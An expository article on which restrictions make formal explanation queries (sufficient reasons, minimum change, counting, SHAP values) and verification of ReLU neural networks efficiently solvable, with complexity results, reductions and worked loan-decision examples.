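# Which restrictions make explanation and verification queries on neural networks efficiently solvable

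## What are explanation and verification queries, and why are they hard for neural networks?

A neural network is a function built from many simple units, called neurons, whose numerical weights are learned from data. Anyone with the network can read its weights, but can seldom tell from them why a particular loan application failed, or whether a slightly different application would have failed too. Two lines of research turn such questions into exact mathematical problems. In formal explanation, researchers look for the parts of an input that determined the network's decision, or for the smallest change that would have altered it. In formal verification, they look for a proof that no input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. In both cases, the answer must hold for every input concerned, including those nobody has tried. Testing the network on examples, or trying and failing to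 fool it, cannot guarantee this.

The guarantee can take a lot of computing time. A network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2^100 possible input combinations, about 10^30, and for most of these questions every known method must search exponentially many possibilities in the worst case. Researchers have therefore looked for restrictions on the network or the question that make this search unnecessary. Stating what a restriction achieves requires exact definitions of the network, the question and the word "efficient".

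### A network with three inputs

In a feedforward network, values pass from the inputs through one or more hidden layers of neurons to the output. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the result z. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs max(0, z), and a network whose hidden neurons all use it is a ReLU network. The output neuron uses the step function, which turns z into a decision by outputting 1 if z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise.

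The following network has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and three hidden neurons:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
h2 = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2)
h3 = max(0, x3)
output = step(h1 + h2 + h3 − 1)
```

Together h1 and h2 contribute 1 when x1 and x2 are equal and 0 when they differ, so the network outputs 1 exactly when x1 = x2 or x3 = 1. For example, the network could be a crude loan check, where x1 is whether the applicant reports a high income, x2 is whether the employer reports the same applicant's income as high, and x3 is whether there is a guarantor. The network approves the loan if the two reports agree or there is a guarantor. A single step neuron could not compute this rule, because no weighted sum puts the pairs (0,0) and (1,1) on one side of a threshold and (0,1) and (1,0) on the other.

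The input dimension d is the number of input features, here 3. The depth is the number of hidden layers, here 1, and the width is the largest number of neurons in any hidden layer, here 3. Many papers also count the output layer and would call this a two-layer network.

### The queries

Let f(x) be the decision on input x, and let S be a set of features. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) calls S a sufficient reason for f(x) if every input that agrees with x on S gets the same decision as x. Other authors call it an abductive explanation. For example, the network approves a loan for the applicant (1,1,1). The set {x3} is a sufficient reason for this decision because having a guarantor is enough for approval. The set {x1, x2} is also a sufficient reason, because two matching reports are enough too. The set {x1} is not, because the network refuses (1,0,0).

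Three queries follow from this definition. The first, *checking a sufficient reason*, is to decide whether a given S is one. The second is to find a *subset-minimal sufficient reason*, which stops being sufficient if any single feature is removed. The third is to find a *minimum sufficient reason*, which has the fewest features of any sufficient reason. For the applicant above, {x1, x2} is subset-minimal but not minimum, because {x3} is also sufficient and has only one feature. Complexity theorists usually turn the third query into a yes-or-no question by asking whether there is a sufficient reason with at most k features.

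*Minimum change* is the smallest number of features that must be altered to change the decision. Neither removing the guarantor nor changing one income report alone changes our applicant's decision, but doing both does, so the minimum change is 2. The altered features, here {x1, x3} or {x2, x3}, form a contrastive or counterfactual explanation. Altering the features in a set S can change the decision exactly when the features outside S are not a sufficient reason.

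A *counting query* fixes some features and counts the ways of filling in the rest, called completions, that lead to a given decision. In the small network, if no features are fixed, 6 of the 8 completions lead to output 1. Dividing the count by the total number of completions gives the probability of that decision when the unfixed features are independent and uniformly random.

*SHAP values* spread a decision over the features as numerical scores. Let v(S) be the average output over inputs that agree with x on S, with the other features drawn at random. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, give the value of feature i as the sum, over all sets S that do not contain i, of

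```
|S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!  ·  ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )
```

This is the average gain from revealing feature i over all possible orders of revealing the features. For the applicant (1,1,1) and uniformly random features, the guarantor gets 1/6 and each income report gets 1/24.

The last query is the *verification query*, which Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) state in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* as the question of whether all inputs in a set X lead to outputs in a set Y. Usually X is a ball around some input or a region bounded by linear inequalities. The network's output may be a real number instead of a yes or no. Checking a sufficient reason is a special case, in which X contains the inputs that agree with x on S and Y contains only f(x).

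### How hard each query is

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time to solve them grows with the length of the input. Here the input contains the whole description of the network, including its weights.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time at most a fixed power of the input length. Checking a sufficient reason is in P if the model is a decision tree instead of a neural network. An algorithm can delete the branches that contradict the fixed features and check whether all the leaves that can still be reached have the same label.

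NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. Minimum change is in NP because an altered input serves as the certificate, which one can check by running the network on it and counting how many features differ. coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has such a certificate. Checking a sufficient reason for a neural network's output is in coNP because a single completion with a different output refutes the claim, but nobody knows how to give every true claim a comparably short proof.

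The minimum sufficient reason query nests one search inside another. One guesses a set of k features, then must confirm that *every* completion keeps the decision. Problems of this "there is a choice such that for all responses" form make up Σ2p, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. They would be in NP if the checker could solve any NP problem in a single step. The counting query belongs to #P, the class of problems that involve counting certificates instead of finding one.

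A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, which most experts think is impossible. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proved that four of the queries are complete for the classes just described when the network is a ReLU network with Boolean inputs. The table also includes the other three queries.

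| Query | Complexity for ReLU networks | Known hard problem behind the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | NP-complete | Vertex cover |
| Checking a sufficient reason | coNP-complete | Tautology |
| Subset-minimal sufficient reason | NP-hard | Satisfiability |
| Minimum sufficient reason | Σ2p-complete | Shortest implicant core |
| Counting | #P-complete | Counting satisfying assignments |
| SHAP values | #P-hard | Counting |
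| Verification, real inputs | coNP-complete | Unsatisfiability |

Barceló and colleagues proposed these complexity classes as a stand-in for interpretability, though they did not claim that this was the right notion of it. Decision trees do better by this measure because minimum change and counting queries take polynomial time for them. But the minimum sufficient reason query is NP-complete even for decision trees.

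### Why: a network can contain any Boolean formula

All the entries for Boolean inputs use one construction, in which Barceló and colleagues turn any Boolean circuit into an equivalent ReLU network in polynomial time. Known problems about formulas can then be translated into queries about networks. If x is 0 or 1, the neuron max(0, 1 − x) computes NOT x. If x1, …, xn are all 0 or 1, the neuron max(0, x1 + … + xn − (n − 1)) computes their AND, since it outputs 1 when all of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. An OR is a NOT of an AND of NOTs. A neuron with weight 1 and bias 0 copies a 0 or a 1 unchanged, so adding such neurons to the shorter paths arranges the gates in layers. The output neuron computes step(2v − 1) from the last gate's value v.

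The hardness proof is shortest for checking a sufficient reason. We build a network that computes a formula F and evaluate it on one input. If the output is 0, F is not a tautology. If the output is 1, F is a tautology exactly when the empty set is a sufficient reason, because an empty sufficient reason means that the network outputs 1 on every input. Counting is hard by the same construction, because the completions with output 1 are the satisfying assignments of F.

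The hardness proof for minimum change starts from the vertex cover problem, which asks whether a graph has a set of at most k vertices that touches every edge. The network computes a formula that has one variable per vertex and requires at least one end of each edge to be 1. If the graph has an edge, the network outputs 0 on the all-zero input. Changing that output by flipping at most k inputs then means choosing at most k vertices that cover every edge.

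The proof for minimum sufficient reasons takes more care. It uses a problem of Christopher Umans, which starts from a formula t1 OR … OR tn in which each term is an AND of literals. The problem is to decide whether some k literals of the last term suffice to make the whole formula true. If the network computed this formula directly and the input satisfied tn, a short reason might include features that do not occur in tn. To prevent this, Barceló and colleagues make k + 1 copies of every variable outside tn, write out the formula once with each set of copies, and join the results with AND. A reason with at most k features must miss at least one set of copies entirely, so its features from tn must make that copy of the formula true on their own.

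Finding even one subset-minimal reason is also hard. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, by Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, shows this for networks of threshold units and for binarised networks, and the gates above extend the argument to ReLU networks. Given a formula, the proof adds a variable that does not occur in it and requires at least one variable to be 0. The all-ones input then gets a 0. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every input gets a 0, and the only subset-minimal reason for the all-ones input's output is the empty set. If the formula is satisfiable, some input gets a 1, so every reason contains at least one feature. Finding one subset-minimal reason and checking whether it is empty therefore decides whether the formula is satisfiable.

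SHAP values are hard to compute because counting the inputs that get a 1 is hard. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) states that the SHAP values of all features add up to f(x) minus the probability that a random input gets a 1. In the small network, they add up to 1/6 + 1/24 + 1/24 = 1/4, which is 1 − 6/8. A fast program for SHAP values would therefore give a fast program for counting. Arenas and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, computing SHAP values is at least as hard as counting for any class of Boolean classifiers.

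These are worst-case results. Their proofs use networks built to encode formulas rather than networks obtained by training. If the standard conjectures hold, the results rule out an algorithm that is fast on every network, but they don't establish how long a query takes on a particular trained network.

### Real-valued inputs

Verification usually concerns real-valued inputs, for which neither membership in coNP nor coNP-hardness is obvious. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired an earlier proof by Guy Katz and colleagues. They work with the complementary problem of whether some input in a given set leads to an output in a given set. That problem is NP-complete, so verification is coNP-complete.

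To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself as the certificate, but they gave no bound on how many digits it might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU neuron's sum is negative. Fixing this pattern makes every neuron a linear function, so a linear program can find a counterexample in polynomial time or show that there is none. It also follows that if a counterexample exists, there is one with polynomially many digits.

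For hardness, they must stop the real inputs from taking values between 0 and 1, where the logic gates no longer behave like logic. Katz and colleagues had a gadget for this purpose, but it let every value in the interval through. The corrected version computes

```
max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2
```

which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and nowhere else. Demanding a zero from one such gadget per input turns the continuous problem back into a Boolean one.

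### When a parameter is small

An NP-hard query may still be manageable if some number k, such as the number of inputs or the size of the explanation, stays small. Parameterized complexity makes this precise, and *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) summarises the classes. A problem with inputs of size n is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it within f(k) · n^c steps. Here the exponent c must be constant, but f can be any computable function. It is in XP if it can be solved in time n^f(k), which is polynomial for each fixed k, but the exponent may grow with k.

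Suppose n is 1,000 and a machine carries out a billion steps a second. An algorithm that takes 2^k · n steps needs 8 microseconds for k = 3 and a millisecond for k = 10. An algorithm that takes n^k steps needs one second for k = 3 and about thirty trillion years for k = 10. Vertex cover has an algorithm of the faster kind. Nobody has found one for clique, the search for k vertices that are all joined to one another, and most experts think that none exists. Clique is complete for a class called W[1], and a W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as clique in this sense. W[2], W[3] and so on are harder levels. An FPT algorithm can still be slow, because f can grow very quickly. For example, 2^(2^k) is 256 for k = 3 and has 309 digits for k = 10.

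The worst outcome is that the problem is NP-hard even when the parameter k is fixed at some constant, such as 1. Then not even an XP algorithm exists, unless P = NP.

The parameterized complexity of verification depends on the parameter chosen. With the number k of ReLU neurons as the parameter, the problem is FPT. Sälzer and Lange's method solves one linear program for each of at most 2^k activation patterns, so at most 8 for three neurons and 1,024 for ten. With the input dimension as the parameter and the depth fixed, Froese and colleagues give an XP algorithm. They also prove W[1]-hardness even for one hidden layer, so an FPT algorithm is unlikely. With depth as the parameter, the problem is already hard at a constant value, since Sälzer and Lange proved hardness for networks with a single hidden layer.

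### Three uses of the word "tractable"

A query described as tractable may have a polynomial-time algorithm. It may instead have an FPT or XP algorithm, which is useful only when the parameter is small. Or it may be solvable with polynomially many calls to a verifier, a program that answers verification queries, though each call is itself a coNP-hard problem in general.

The last sense matters because much explanation software works that way. To find a subset-minimal sufficient reason, the software starts with all d features and goes through them one by one, dropping each feature if the verifier confirms that the remaining ones suffice without it. This takes d calls, or 784 for a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels. One pass is enough because adding features to a sufficient reason leaves it sufficient, so a feature that could not be dropped earlier still cannot be dropped after the set shrinks.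 Finding the minimum change takes even fewer calls when the inputs are Boolean. The number of altered features is then a linear function of the new input, so a verifier that accepts linear constraints can check whether any input within k changes gets a different decision, and a binary search over k takes about log2(d) calls. No such shortcut is known for finding the minimum sufficient reason, and the problem's Σ2p-completeness makes one unlikely.

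### What a restriction has to specify

Whether a class of networks is "easy" depends on the query. For a single neuron, finding a minimum sufficient reason takes polynomial time, but counting is #P-complete. For binarised networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) reports that SHAP values can be computed efficiently when width and sparsity are fixed, but remain hard to compute at constant depth.

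The answer to a query on the same network can depend on the input domain. Suppose a lender requires that the small network approve every input with x1 ≥ 1/2, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0. Over Boolean inputs, only (1,1,0) qualifies, and the network approves it. Over real inputs, (1/2, 1, 0) also qualifies, but its final sum is −1/2, so the requirement fails. The domain can also change the complexity. If there are only a few Boolean inputs, one can try all 2^d combinations, but Froese and colleagues proved that verification is hard even with a single real input if the depth is unlimited. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that, for deep networks with one real input, deciding whether some input meets an output condition is NP-complete at width 3 if the input must come from a particular discrete set, and at width 4 if it can be any number between 0 and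 1. The width 3 case is still open for the whole interval.

The difficulty of a query can also depend on how the weights are written. Barceló and colleagues write them in binary, so a weight of 2^100 takes up only about a hundred digits. An algorithm whose running time grows with the value of the weight is then exponential, though it would count as polynomial if the weights were in unary, where 5 is written as five strokes. Counting for a single neuron has such an algorithm. With hidden layers, counting remains #P-complete even in unary, because the gates for NOT and AND need only small integers. Sälzer and Lange found that verification also stays hard when every weight and bias in the network is either zero, one fixed positive value or one fixed negative value.

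## What is easy for a single neuron, and what changes with one small hidden layer?

The simplest network has no hidden layer. It is a single output neuron, also called a perceptron or a linear classifier, which adds its weighted inputs and a bias and outputs 1 if the resulting score is at least 0. A points-based credit scorecard works this way. Suppose a lender uses four yes-or-no features and a bias of −4:

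| Feature | Weight | Applicant's value |
|---|---|---|
| x1: steady job | 5 | 1 |
| x2: savings | 3 | 1 |
| x3: missed payment | −2 | 0 |
| x4: existing customer | 1 | 1 |

The applicant's score is 5 + 3 + 0 + 1 − 4 = 5, so the lender approves the loan.

### Sorting the features by importance

Barceló and colleagues find both the minimum change and a minimum sufficient reason by sorting the features by importance. For an input with output 1, they define a feature's importance as how many points the score loses if that feature flips. This is the weight if the feature is 1 and minus the weight if it is 0. A negative importance means that flipping the feature raises the score. The applicant's four features have importances 5, 3, 2 and 1. For an input with output 0, the signs are reversed.

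Each feature contributes to the score separately, so flipping several features lowers the score by the sum of their importances. Flipping the k most important features therefore lowers the score at least as much as flipping any other k features. This means that flipping features in order of importance until the score falls below 0 gives the minimum change. Removing the applicant's job lowers the score to 0, which is still enough for approval. Removing the savings as well lowers it to −3, so the minimum change is 2. If flipping every feature with positive importance leaves the score at 0 or above, no change alters the decision.

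A sufficient reason has to withstand the worst possible completion. If the features in S are fixed, the score is lowest when every free feature with positive importance flips and the others stay as they are:

```
lowest score = score − (sum of the positive importances outside S)
```

S is a sufficient reason exactly when this number is at least 0, so checking a given S takes one pass through the features. If nothing is fixed, the applicant's lowest possible score is 5 − 11 = −6. Fixing x1 raises it to −1, and fixing x2 as well raises it to 2, so {x1, x2} is sufficient.

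Sorting always gives a minimum reason. If a sufficient reason with k features contains a feature that is less important than one it leaves out, swapping the two cannot reduce the lowest score, so the set remains sufficient. Repeating such swaps turns the set into the k most important features. Therefore, if those are not sufficient, no other k features are. For the applicant, the most important single feature is not enough, so the minimum is 2.

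The order in which features are dropped matters. The set {x2, x3, x4} is also a subset-minimal sufficient reason, with a lowest score of exactly 0, and software that drops features one at a time would return these three features if it dropped x1 first. Sorting the features avoids this, and Barceló and colleagues show that it takes only linear time in the length of the neuron's description.

The same method works for real-valued features that range over intervals. A feature's importance is then the most it can lower the score within its interval, which happens at one of the endpoints. Verifying a single neuron over a box of inputs is equally simple.

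### Counting depends on the size of the weights

We can count how many of the 16 possible applicants the lender would approve by starting from our applicant, who has the highest score, with 5 points to spare. Flipping a feature lowers the score by 5, 3, 2 or 1 points, depending on the feature, so the approved applicants correspond to the subsets of {5, 3, 2, 1} that add up to at most 5. There are eight such subsets: the empty set, the four single numbers, 3 + 2, 3 + 1 and 2 + 1.

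The counting version of the knapsack problem is to count the subsets of given numbers whose sum is at most a capacity K, and it is #P-complete. Barceló and colleagues reduce it to counting the inputs on which a single neuron outputs 1. They use the numbers as weights and set the bias to −(K + 1), so the neuron outputs 1 exactly when the sum exceeds K. Subtracting the number of such inputs from 2^n, where n is the number of items, gives the answer to the knapsack problem. Counting is therefore #P-complete even without a hidden layer. The sorting trick doesn't help because it finds only the extreme scores, not how many inputs lie between them.

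The hardness requires large weights. If the weights are small integers, one can count the subsets with a dynamic programme, which builds up the answer from smaller cases. Let N(i, C) be the number of subsets of the first i costs with a sum of at most C. Each such subset either leaves out the i-th cost s_i or includes it, so

```
N(i, C) = N(i − 1, C) + N(i − 1, C − s_i)
```

where N(0, C) is 1 if C ≥ 0, and N(i, C) is 0 if C is negative. For the lender's neuron this gives the following table:

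| Costs considered | C = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 5, 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The last entry is the answer, 8. A neuron with 100 inputs and integer weights between −10 and 10 needs a table with at most about 100,000 entries. If the weights are around 2^100, the table can have more than 10^30 columns. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar but more complicated dynamic programme for computing SHAP values, assuming independent features. Computing SHAP values for a single neuron is also #P-hard when the weights are large.

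### Approximate counts and probable reasons

Even with large weights, one can approximate the count for a neuron to within any chosen relative error ε. Barceló and colleagues point out that existing deterministic algorithms for approximately counting knapsack solutions do this in time polynomial in the input length and 1/ε. *Approximately Counting Knapsack Solutions in Subquadratic Time* (2024) gives a faster, randomized algorithm, whose running time grows more slowly than the square of the number of items.

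For networks with hidden layers, no such algorithm exists unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. An estimate with a small relative error must be 0 when the true count is 0 and positive otherwise, so it would show whether a formula encoded as a network is satisfiable. A weaker estimate is possible for every network, since about 26,500 random inputs are enough to estimate the proportion with output 1 to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence. But if only one input in a billion has output 1, the sample will almost certainly contain no such input.

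This weaker kind of estimate is still useful for shortening explanations. In *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) study sets of features that guarantee the decision with probability at least δ when the other features are uniformly random. One of their example neurons has 1,000 features. The first has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1, and the output is 1 if the weighted sum reaches 1,250. If every feature is 1, each minimum sufficient reason contains the first feature and 250 others. Yet fixing only the first feature at 1 gives output 1 with probability at least 0.999999. Similarly, for the lender's neuron, a steady job alone leads to approval in 7 of the 8 possible cases.

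Finding the smallest such set exactly is hard because it can require an exact count. Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid this by allowing a small error ε in δ. Their algorithm adds features in order of importance until the probability, estimated by sampling, reaches the target. Sampling is unreliable when the true probability is almost equal to the target, so the algorithm first picks the target at random between δ − ε and δ + ε, which makes such closeness unlikely. Its running time is roughly proportional to d/(ε²γ²), where γ is the allowed probability of failure.

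### Decision trees are easy and hard in different places

As noted in the previous section, decision trees make counting easy but leave the minimum sufficient reason query NP-complete. Exactly 2^(d − ℓ) inputs reach a leaf below ℓ tests, so counting only requires adding these numbers over the leaves labelled 1. The hardness of the minimum sufficient reason query does not depend on large numbers.

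Barceló and colleagues prove this with the problem of finding k vertices in a directed graph without cycles such that every other vertex has an incoming edge from one of them. They number the vertices so that every edge runs from a lower number to a higher one, and give the tree one feature per vertex. The tree tests the features from the highest number down. At the first feature that is 0, it tests the features of that vertex's predecessors (the vertices with an edge into it) and outputs 1 if any of them is 1. If no feature is 0, it also outputs 1.

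Suppose every feature of the input is 1. If the fixed features solve the graph problem, any vertex whose feature is changed to 0 has a fixed predecessor with value 1, so the output stays 1. If instead some unfixed vertex has no fixed predecessor, setting that vertex and all its predecessors to 0 while leaving the higher-numbered vertices at 1 changes the output to 0. The sufficient reasons are therefore exactly the solutions to the graph problem. The problem is difficult because a feature's usefulness depends on which others are fixed, so the features can't be sorted in a single order.

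Even approximate answers are hard to find for trees. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) studies the probabilistic reasons described above. Subercaseaux and colleagues restate its result for their version of the problem. Any polynomial-time method will sometimes return a set almost d times as large as necessary, unless satisfiability has a surprisingly fast algorithm.

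| Query | Neuron, large weights | Neuron, small integer weights | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Checking a sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Minimum sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Counting | #P-complete | polynomial | polynomial |
| SHAP values, independent features | #P-hard | polynomial | polynomial |

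Neither trees nor neurons with arbitrary weights are easier for every query. Every query in the table is easy for a single neuron with small integer weights, but such a neuron can express very little, as the loan rule in the previous section showed.

### Two hidden neurons are enough for hardness

Adding a hidden layer with just two neurons makes most of these queries hard, if the inputs are Boolean and the weights may be large. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the positive integers z1, …, zn add up to exactly t. For example, some of the numbers 6, 4 and 2 add up to 8, but none add up to 5. The problem is NP-complete, and Bassan and colleagues reduce it to queries about two linear classifiers that decide together. In a ReLU network, the construction looks like this:

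```
s  = z1·x1 + … + zn·xn
h1 = max(0, s − t)
h2 = max(0, t − s)
output = step(−h1 − h2)
```

The sum h1 + h2 is the distance between s and t. The output is therefore 1 exactly when s = t, that is, when the inputs set to 1 select a subset with the target sum.

On the all-zero input, s is 0 and the network outputs 0. The empty set is a sufficient reason for this output exactly when no subset adds up to t, so checking a sufficient reason is coNP-hard. The same argument shows that verification over Boolean inputs is coNP-hard. Minimum change is NP-hard because changing the input can alter the decision exactly when some subset adds up to t. Finding one subset-minimal reason is also NP-hard, by the same argument as for formulas.

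Minimum sufficient reasons become as hard as they are for arbitrary networks once there are a few more neurons. Bassan and colleagues prove Σ2p-hardness for a majority vote among five linear classifiers. Each of these can be replaced with two ReLU neurons, so ten hidden neurons in one layer suffice. The proof starts from a version of subset sum in which one must choose k numbers from a given list so that no selection of the remaining numbers brings the total to T. The five classifiers output 1 under the following conditions:

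- the total is below T;
- the total is above T;
- at least k features from the list are 1;
- always;
- every feature is 1.

The task is to explain the network's output on the all-ones input. On any other input, three classifiers output 1 only if the total differs from T and at least k listed features are 1. A sufficient reason with k features must therefore contain only listed features, because otherwise a completion could set fewer than k of them to 1. It must also rule out a total of T, however the other features are set. Finding such a reason means choosing k features that work for every setting of the rest, which is the pattern of a Σ2p problem.

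A pair of decision trees does not have this effect. With k trees of at most m leaves each, an algorithm can try all m^k combinations of one leaf per tree and check which are compatible. Leaves are compatible unless two of them require different values of the same feature, which is easy to check, unlike the compatibility of two weighted sums. For a fixed number of trees, this gives polynomial-time algorithms for checking a sufficient reason, minimum change and counting.

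Small weights help, as they do with counting for a single neuron. The output of a network with one hidden layer of h neurons depends only on the h weighted sums. If the weights are small integers, a dynamic program can process the inputs one by one, recording how many partial inputs lead to each combination of sums. This answers the counting query and determines whether a set of features is sufficient. Recording the fewest flips for each combination gives the minimum change. With 100 inputs and weights between −10 and 10, there are at most about a million combinations for two neurons, but about 10^15 for five. The method therefore takes polynomial time for each fixed h, but the exponent grows with h.

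### With real-valued inputs, a few neurons are manageable

The subset-sum problem is no longer hard if each input of the network can take any value between 0 and 1. With the numbers 6, 4 and 2, setting every input to 5/12 gives a total of 5, which is impossible when inputs must be 0 or 1. The same method reaches any target between 0 and the sum of all the numbers.

The same holds for any network with few ReLU neurons, because Sälzer and Lange's method solves one linear programme for each activation pattern, and h neurons have at most 2^h patterns. A pattern fixes which neurons are active and pass on their weighted sums, and which are inactive and output 0. Each linear programme has one inequality per neuron, which keeps the neuron's weighted sum on the side of 0 that the pattern requires, and searches for the permitted input that violates the output requirement most. Every input belongs to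 at least one pattern, so the method finds a counterexample if there is one, whatever the network's depth.

The loan network with three hidden neurons from the previous section shows how this works. The lender required approval whenever x1 ≥ 1/2, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0. In this region x1 + x2 − 1 is always positive, so the first neuron must be active and the second inactive, which leaves two of the eight activation patterns. Both require minimising x1 − 1 for x1 between 1/2 and 1. The minimum is −1/2, at x1 = 1/2, which is the counterexample given earlier.

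Boolean inputs make the subset-sum network hard to analyse. The network has only four activation patterns, but for a given pattern one must still satisfy several linear inequalities using only zeros and ones. This is an integer programme, which is NP-hard in general, whereas the same inequalities with real inputs form a linear programme. The distinction does not matter for a single neuron, because a linear function on a box reaches its minimum at a corner, and the corners of the box [0, 1]^d are exactly the Boolean inputs. Once the hidden neurons add their own inequalities, the best point may not be a corner.

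The algorithm also helps with some explanation queries when the features are real numbers in given intervals. Checking a sufficient reason takes at most 2^h linear programmes, and finding a subset-minimal one takes at most d times as many. For fixed h, the minimum sufficient reason query drops from Σ2p to NP, because one can check a proposed set in polynomial time.

Minimum change stays NP-hard even with two hidden neurons and real inputs, because one still has to choose which features to alter. To see this, take positive integers p1, …, pn, all smaller than M, and ask whether exactly k of them add up to P, which is also NP-complete. Let the inputs range from 0 to 1, and let the network compute

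```
a = p1·x1 + … + pn·xn
b = (M − p1)·x1 + … + (M − pn)·xn
output = step( −max(0, P − a) − max(0, k·M − P − b) )
```

The output is 1 only if a ≥ P and b ≥ kM − P. Adding these inequalities shows that the inputs must sum to at least k. If we start from all zeros and change at most k features, we must therefore set exactly k of them to 1. The first inequality then requires the chosen numbers to sum to at least P, and the second requires them to sum to at most P.

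The number of linear programmes also grows quickly: 20 neurons could need about a million, and 50 about 10^15.

### One hidden layer is hard if it can be wide

Limiting the depth alone does not make verification easy. Sälzer and Lange prove this by translating 3SAT formulas into networks. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses that must all hold, each joining three literals with OR, and deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete. Their network has one hidden layer and one output, and its inputs range from 0 to 1. For each of the n variables x, two neurons compute the distance of x from 1/2, as in the gadget described earlier, and the network adds this distance to the output. The distance reaches its maximum of 1/2 only if x is 0 or 1. For each clause, the network subtracts a penalty from the output. The penalty for the clause "x1 or x2 or not x3" is max(0, x3 − x1 − x2), which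 is 1 if x1 = x2 = 0 and x3 = 1, and 0 for every other Boolean input.

The output can therefore never exceed n/2, and it reaches n/2 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied. Deciding whether some input gives an output of n/2 solves the satisfiability problem. This does not contradict the 2^h algorithm, because the construction needs two neurons per variable to recreate Boolean inputs inside a continuous box.

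A formula with m clauses leads to 2n + m hidden neurons. According to the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture, 3SAT takes exponential time in n + m in the worst case. If this is true, verification must take exponential time in h, and a better algorithm could only reduce the base of the exponential below 2.

Restricting the weights to small values doesn't help here, since every weight in this network is already −1, 0 or 1. The biases take a few other values, such as 1/2. Sälzer and Lange's proof for three weight and bias values, mentioned in the previous section, uses six hidden layers. They also show that verification stays hard if every neuron has at most two inputs with non-zero weights, but that proof also uses more than one hidden layer.

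Hardness does not require the box, although the proof relies on its corners. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that the positivity problem is NP-complete, which means deciding whether a network with one hidden layer, one output and no biases gives a positive output for at least one real input.

Their proof starts from a graph whose edges have positive or negative integer weights. The question is whether one can divide the vertices into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input per vertex and two hidden neurons per edge, which together compute the distance between the two inputs:

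```
output = sum over edges {i, j} of  w_ij · ( max(0, x_i − x_j) + max(0, x_j − x_i) )
```

If the vertices in one group have the value 1 and the others 0, the output is the total weight of the edges between the groups, so a positive total gives a positive output.

The converse must hold for all real inputs. For example, suppose a triangle has weights w12 = 2, w23 = −1 and w13 = −2, and the input is x1 = 0.5, x2 = 3, x3 = 0. The output is 2 · 2.5 − 1 · 3 − 2 · 0.5 = 1. Sorting the input values gives 0, 0.5 and 3, with gaps of 0.5 and 2.5. Dividing the vertices at the first gap separates vertex 3 from the others, and the edges between the two sides have a total weight of −3. Dividing them at the second gap separates vertex 2, with a total weight of 1. Multiplying each total by its gap and adding the results gives the output again, 0.5 · (−3) + 2.5 · 1 = 1. Every input can be broken down like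 this, and the gaps are never negative, so a positive output means that at least one of the divisions has a positive total.

Because the network has no biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. If the network has a positive output anywhere, it therefore has one arbitrarily close to the origin, and adding suitable biases can shift this behavior from the origin to any other point. Froese and colleagues conclude that verifying a network with one hidden layer is coNP-hard for every set of inputs that contains a ball, however small, so checking only tiny changes to an input does not avoid the worst case.

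Barceló and colleagues found that, assuming a conjecture from parameterized complexity, small changes are harder to find in deeper networks, so depth still matters on a finer scale. But restricting a network to one hidden layer makes verification polynomial only if something else is also bounded, such as the number of hidden neurons or the number of inputs.

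## Does a small number of inputs help?

Some networks have only a few inputs but many neurons. For example, a controller for a simple machine may pass a position and a speed through a hundred hidden neurons. With only two inputs, almost none of the 2^100 activation patterns can occur. An algorithm can list the ones that do and solve a linear programme for each, whereas solving one for each of the 2^100 patterns would take far too long.

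### Counting the regions

A neuron in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive at the points where its weighted sum is 0. These points form a hyperplane, which is a single point if the network has one input, a line if it has two and a plane if it has three. The neurons' hyperplanes cut the input space into regions. No neuron switches inside a region, so a network with one hidden layer computes a linear function there.

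In the loan network, the first two neurons both switch between active and inactive at the plane x1 + x2 = 1, and the third switches at x3 = 0. Three neurons could have up to eight activation patterns, but these two planes divide the input space into only four regions. Only two regions extend into the box where every input lies between 0 and 1. The final sum is x1 + x2 + x3 − 2 in one and x3 − x1 − x2 in the other.

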